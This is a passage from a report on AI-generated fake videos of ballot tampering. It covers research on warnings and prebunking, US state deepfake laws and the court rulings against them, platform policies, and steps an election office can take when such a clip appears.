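| General warning, bribe (Clark and Lewandowsky) | 24.0 points | 7.6 points | 24% |
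| Warning on the clip, bribe (Clark and Lewandowsky) | 39.4 points | 23.9 points | 38% |
| Warning on the clip, influencer (Clark and Lewandowsky) | 31.5 points | 4.4 points | 12% |
| Training with examples (Geissler and colleagues) | 13.0 points | 4.0 points | 23% |
| Training with written tips (Geissler and colleagues) | 7.5 points | 1.0 point | 12% |

These thresholds are rough because each of Clark and Lewandowsky's figures could be off by 14 to 20 points, and training might have no downside at all.

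General warnings and training affect how people judge everything they see afterwards, most of which is real. In the Canadian sample, about 6% of election images were AI-generated, which is below every threshold in the table. In 1,000 images with that share of fakes, training with examples would help someone catch about 8 more fakes but wrongly reject about 37 more real pictures. If believing a fake were ten times as bad as doubting a real clip, the threshold for this training would fall to about 3%, below the share of fakes in the Canadian sample.

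For labels, q is the share that are correct. Labels based on a watermark could be right more than 90% of the time, well above either threshold. Labels based only on a detector might be right one time in four, which is above the threshold from the influencer result but below the one from the bribe result. A platform therefore shouldn't label a ballot video as fake on a detector's score alone.

Labels may also make people trust unlabelled fakes more, an effect the table leaves out. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research that found this. In their own sample, platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes. But Spearing and colleagues note that in other studies, warnings about AI lowered trust in everything instead.

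### Prebunking claims of election fraud

Prebunking is modelled on vaccination. People read a weakened version of a false claim along with the reasons it is wrong, so they have an answer ready when they see the full version.

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested early corrections on 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024. About half first read a prebunking article written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest read an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted one of five rumours, such as widespread voter fraud or hacked election equipment.

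On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the comparison group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunked group. Prebunking mostly stopped the Breitbart article from persuading people and barely changed what they already believed. The two groups ended about half a point apart, which is roughly a tenth of the gap between Republicans and Democrats before the experiment. A smaller but still significant difference remained when 3,520 of the participants answered again at least a week later.

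Trust in the election was harder to protect. Confidence in the national count fell in both groups, but less in the prebunked group, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant at the follow-up.

The researchers refined their instructions to the model by hand on one rumour, then let it write about the other four without editing. They found no sign that the unedited articles worked less well, but only a fifth of the participants saw each rumour, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The model's facts came from a CISA web page that is no longer available, so an election office copying the method would have to supply its own.

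In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 5,432 voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election. This time, they assigned 4,808 participants to a chatbot and 624 to an article. In both formats, some participants received prebunking and the others received material on different topics, such as making a plan to vote. Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points. About a week after the vote, 0.20 points of that remained, but the gain in election confidence had again faded. Chatbots didn't clearly outperform articles at reducing belief, though the article group was too small to reveal a modest difference.

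Belief also fell by 0.48 points for rumours that the prebunking hadn't covered, compared with 0.32 points for those it had. The difference may be due to chance, as there is no obvious reason for prebunking to work better on claims it didn't mention. Even some carry-over to other claims would be useful against ballot videos, because election offices can't predict exactly what the next one will show.

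Both experiments used written articles, not videos of ballot tampering, and participants read the false claims right after the prebunking. An election office that prebunks in September needs the protection to last until a video appears in late October. The follow-ups didn't test this because they measured lingering belief rather than resistance to a new claim. In the later experiment, prebunking raised confidence in the national count but did not significantly raise confidence in the count in participants' own county. This is a serious limit because a ballot video usually becomes a specific accusation when its caption names a county.

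It is also unclear whether prebunking makes people dismiss real evidence. In the August experiment it improved knowledge of election facts, but Linegar and colleagues didn't show anyone a genuine report of wrongdoing. The risk probably depends on the message. Telling voters that stories about ballot tampering are false could discredit a real recording too. A message explaining that Pennsylvania officials may not open mail ballots before Election Day would have exposed the Bucks County video as fake, and would also help voters recognise a real violation.

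## Which laws and platform rules cover a fake ballot video?

Few American rules clearly cover a generated clip that shows no candidate or identifiable person. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, mentions ballots, but a federal judge found it unconstitutional in August 2025. Minnesota's deepfake law is still in force, but it probably applies only to fakes of real people. Platforms' labelling rules cover such a clip more clearly, but platforms apply them unevenly.

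The United States has no federal rules for AI in elections, and the states have reached no consensus, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

### Whom the state laws protect

State laws on election deepfakes usually specify who must appear in the fake, how close to the vote it must be shared, what the sharer must have known or intended, whether a label makes it lawful, and who can go to court. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with candidates in mind. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) sets a 60-day period around the start of voting in a candidate election. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Injunctive and civil relief* (2025), an injured candidate or the candidate's party can ask a court to stop a violation. That section doesn't give the same right to a county clerk whom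 a video falsely accuses of shredding ballots.

The table compares AB 2839 with Minnesota's law. The Minnesota column draws on Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a 2024 amendment reproduced by AGORA, and the list of possible plaintiffs in FindLaw's *Use of deep fake technology to influence an election*.

| | California's AB 2839 | Minnesota's deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
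| What the fake must show | A candidate, elected official or elections official, or a ballot, voting machine, voting site or other election equipment | An individual doing or saying something that he or she did not |
| Period | From 120 days before an election, with a limited period afterwards | Includes the 90 days before a party's nominating convention |
| State of mind | Knowledge that the content is false, or recklessness about it | Knowledge that it is a deepfake, or recklessness about it, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result |
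| Labels | Permits labelled parody, and labelled fakes that candidates make of themselves | No exception for parody |
| Who can sue | The government or anyone who receives the content | Prosecutors, the person shown or an injured candidate |

According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)*, the law covers a false depiction of a ballot if it is reasonably likely to make people wrongly doubt an election result. TIME's shredder clip could therefore qualify even though the man in it doesn't exist. But the ballots must relate to an election in California, so the clip would probably need a caption naming a place there.

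AB 2839 applies only to media that someone digitally created or altered to look authentic. It would not cover the Montreal taxi clip, which was real footage with a false caption. It is unclear whether it would cover a staged video like the Bucks County one, because a phone recording of actors is a digital file that nobody has altered.

Minnesota's law is a poor fit for the shredder clip. It applies only if the person shown did not consent, and the person in the clip is invented, so there is no one who could have consented. The law might apply if the caption named a real election worker.

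California also requires candidates and political action committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, a rule that remained in force when a judge first blocked AB 2839, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The rule would not cover an anonymous hoaxer, who is neither a candidate nor a committee.

### The case against AB 2839

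Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire as "Mr Reagan", sued California minutes after the governor signed AB 2839. He had posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satire site The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

Judge John Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its topic must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means available, and Mendez found that California had not done so.

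One of Mendez's objections was that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that undermine confidence in an election but not fakes that increase it. A fake video of workers shredding ballots would have been illegal, but one of the same workers carefully guarding them would have been legal. He also found the wording about undermining confidence too vague because it depends on value judgments. A state could avoid the viewpoint problem by banning both kinds of fake, but that would restrict even more speech.

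Mendez also objected that almost anyone could sue, and that the required label would fill the screen in many parody videos. He suggested narrower options, such as limiting lawsuits to candidates who were actually harmed, banning false statements about when and where to vote, or relying on defamation law. These would do little about an anonymous ballot scene, which harms no particular candidate, gives no voting instructions and shows nobody who could sue.

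That leaves fact-checking and public education, which Mendez also recommended. He cited an expert for the plaintiffs who called Community Notes and X's chatbot Grok "scalable solutions". Later tests make this look optimistic, since most of the false midterm claims NewsGuard sampled had no Community Note, and Grok missed nearly all the Sora videos without a visible watermark. But California had the burden of proof, and neither result existed when Mendez ruled.

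In support of AB 2839, California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Testimony in Support of California AB 2839* praised the law's fast track for court orders, which matters because an ordinary lawsuit can outlast an election. The legislature's findings, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, warned of damage to trust in the ballot count and of a fake video in which an elections official is "caught on tape" calling voting machines insecure. Common Cause's *California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) First Amendment Notes* argued that legislators had tailored the law narrowly to the worst disinformation.

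A fake ballot video supports the state's case better than anything Mendez considered. It persuades viewers only if they think it records a real event, and it isn't a joke or an opinion. A law limited to fabricated evidence of ballot tampering would probably be easier to defend than AB 2839, though it would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

Mendez's order protects only the people and organisations that sued. California could in theory enforce AB 2839 against someone else, who would certainly cite his reasoning.

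The state appealed in September 2025, but the briefs that Kohls's lawyers describe concern a companion law, AB 2655. AB 2655 would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that in January 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reinstate the law. The appeal appears to be pending.

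AB 2655 might not have covered the shredder clip anyway. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF to California* (2026), written by an opponent of the law, describes it as applying to content about candidates or elections officials, and an invented official may not count.

### Minnesota's law survives for now

No court has decided whether Minnesota's deepfake law violates free speech, because the challenges have failed on other grounds. Kohls sued there too, but the district court found that the law didn't cover his videos because he had labelled them as parody. His fellow plaintiff, state legislator Mary Franson, had shared the Harris video without a label, and the Eighth Circuit appeals court concluded that this gave her the right to sue, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But in February 2026 the court refused to block the law because she had waited 16 months after it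 passed to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

X has had no more success challenging Minnesota's deepfake law. In December 2025, a judge ruled that the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Users who spread deepfakes may face charges, but the platform would not, according to FindLaw. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss that version too, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

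Minnesota, like California, argued that true speech can't adequately counter deepfakes. But one of the state's two expert declarations cited an article that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge excluded the whole declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The argument may still be right, but the state lost some of its evidence for it.

Judges in two other states have reasoned similarly to Mendez. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a judge rejected Hawaii's law because the state had not shown that educating voters would work less well. In Montana, a political committee had added pride flags and pronouns to candidates' photographs in its flyers. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the committee and its treasurer won an injunction on 16 September 2026 that protects only them. *Federal court blocks Montana’s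 AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the state therefore couldn't stop their AI advertisements in the midterms. None of these cases involved fake evidence of ballot tampering.

### Voter deception, defamation and foreign operations

Laws against deceiving voters don't require a recognisable person in the picture. A second Minnesota law forbids spreading information within 60 days of an election if the person knows it is materially false and intends it to stop someone from voting. It could apply to a generated, staged or miscaptioned video. But a prosecutor would have to prove that intent, and the maker of a shredding video may instead want to discredit the result or make one side angry enough to vote.

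This law also faces a court challenge. In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction for a group that says some felons can't legally vote until they finish their sentences. Judge Stras (2026) reasoned in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* that false statements about voting don't belong to any traditional category of unprotected speech. Fraud requires that a victim rely on the lie and be harmed by it, whereas the Minnesota law requires only that the speaker intend harm. The injunction covers only the group and its members, so the state could still try to enforce the law against others.

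Stras thought the state could contact the felons concerned, because it has their names and addresses. This works less well for a viral clip, since no election office knows who has watched it. He also objected that the law lets courts stop speech in advance. In a 60-day period, a temporary order could last until after the election, when the speech no longer mattered. The speed that supporters of AB 2839 wanted is therefore also a constitutional problem.

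Defamation law is better established but requires an identifiable victim. An invented worker has no reputation to damage, and the county can't sue because American governments can't bring defamation claims. A real worker might have a case if the caption named her. In December 2023, three years after the 2020 election, a jury ordered Rudy Giuliani to pay about $148 million to Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two Georgia election workers. He had falsely accused them of fraud, partly on the basis of real security footage of a ballot count.

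These laws are hard to use against foreign groups, whose members rarely appear in an American court. The government can charge them anyway, as it did with two Iranians over the 2020 video, or impose sanctions. On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation that it accused of producing deepfakes about candidates in that year's election. Both actions came well after the election. The government can publicly name who made a video much faster, as it did in its statement on the Bucks County video.

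### What platforms forbid

Platforms can largely decide what to do about a fake ballot video because of Section 230. Several have become more permissive about claims of election fraud. In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the results of past US presidential elections. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with notes written by users, which X already relied on. TikTok kept broader rules against election misinformation.

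Platforms have generally been stricter about false voting instructions than about false claims of ballot tampering, so a caption that gives the wrong election date is easier to get removed than one that says workers are shredding ballots.

Rules on AI video fit the ballot scene better because they depend mostly on how realistic a clip looks, not on whom it shows. Since March 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic scenes that never happened. Meta and TikTok introduced similar labeling requirements for realistic AI video. X had a policy against media that may deceive people and lead to harm, which leaves more to the company's judgment. A US senator accused the Harris parody of breaking that policy. These rules date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies can change them at any time.

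Platforms enforce their rules inconsistently. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on about three in five of their test uploads, but on only a third of the deepfakes in ordinary posts. They didn't measure removals or test how platforms respond when an election office reports a fake ballot video.

### On the day a clip appears

Suppose the radio host's post about the invented Alder County appears at noon, two weeks before the election. The county has little chance of getting a court order that afternoon, because it doesn't know who made the clip, the maker may be abroad, and a judge would be reluctant to stop political speech in advance.

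The election office can immediately publish a denial, with a photograph of its own yellow envelopes and an invitation for observers from both parties to recount the ballots it has logged. No law prevents this, and both Mendez and Stras preferred this remedy.

Staff should save the video, the web address, the account name and the time before they report the post, because the platform may delete it. They should then report it under the rule that fits best. If they have good evidence that AI made the clip, reporting it as an unlabelled AI video may work better than reporting it as a false claim of fraud. If the caption also tells people not to return their mail ballots, the platform's rule on voting information is probably the better choice, and the state attorney general may also have a case.

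Officials may ask a platform to act but may not threaten it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

If the post names a worker, the office should first contact the police about her safety, and she can ask a lawyer about defamation later. Signs of a foreign operation should go to the FBI. Any investigation or lawsuit could take months, so the county shouldn't delay its denial for either.
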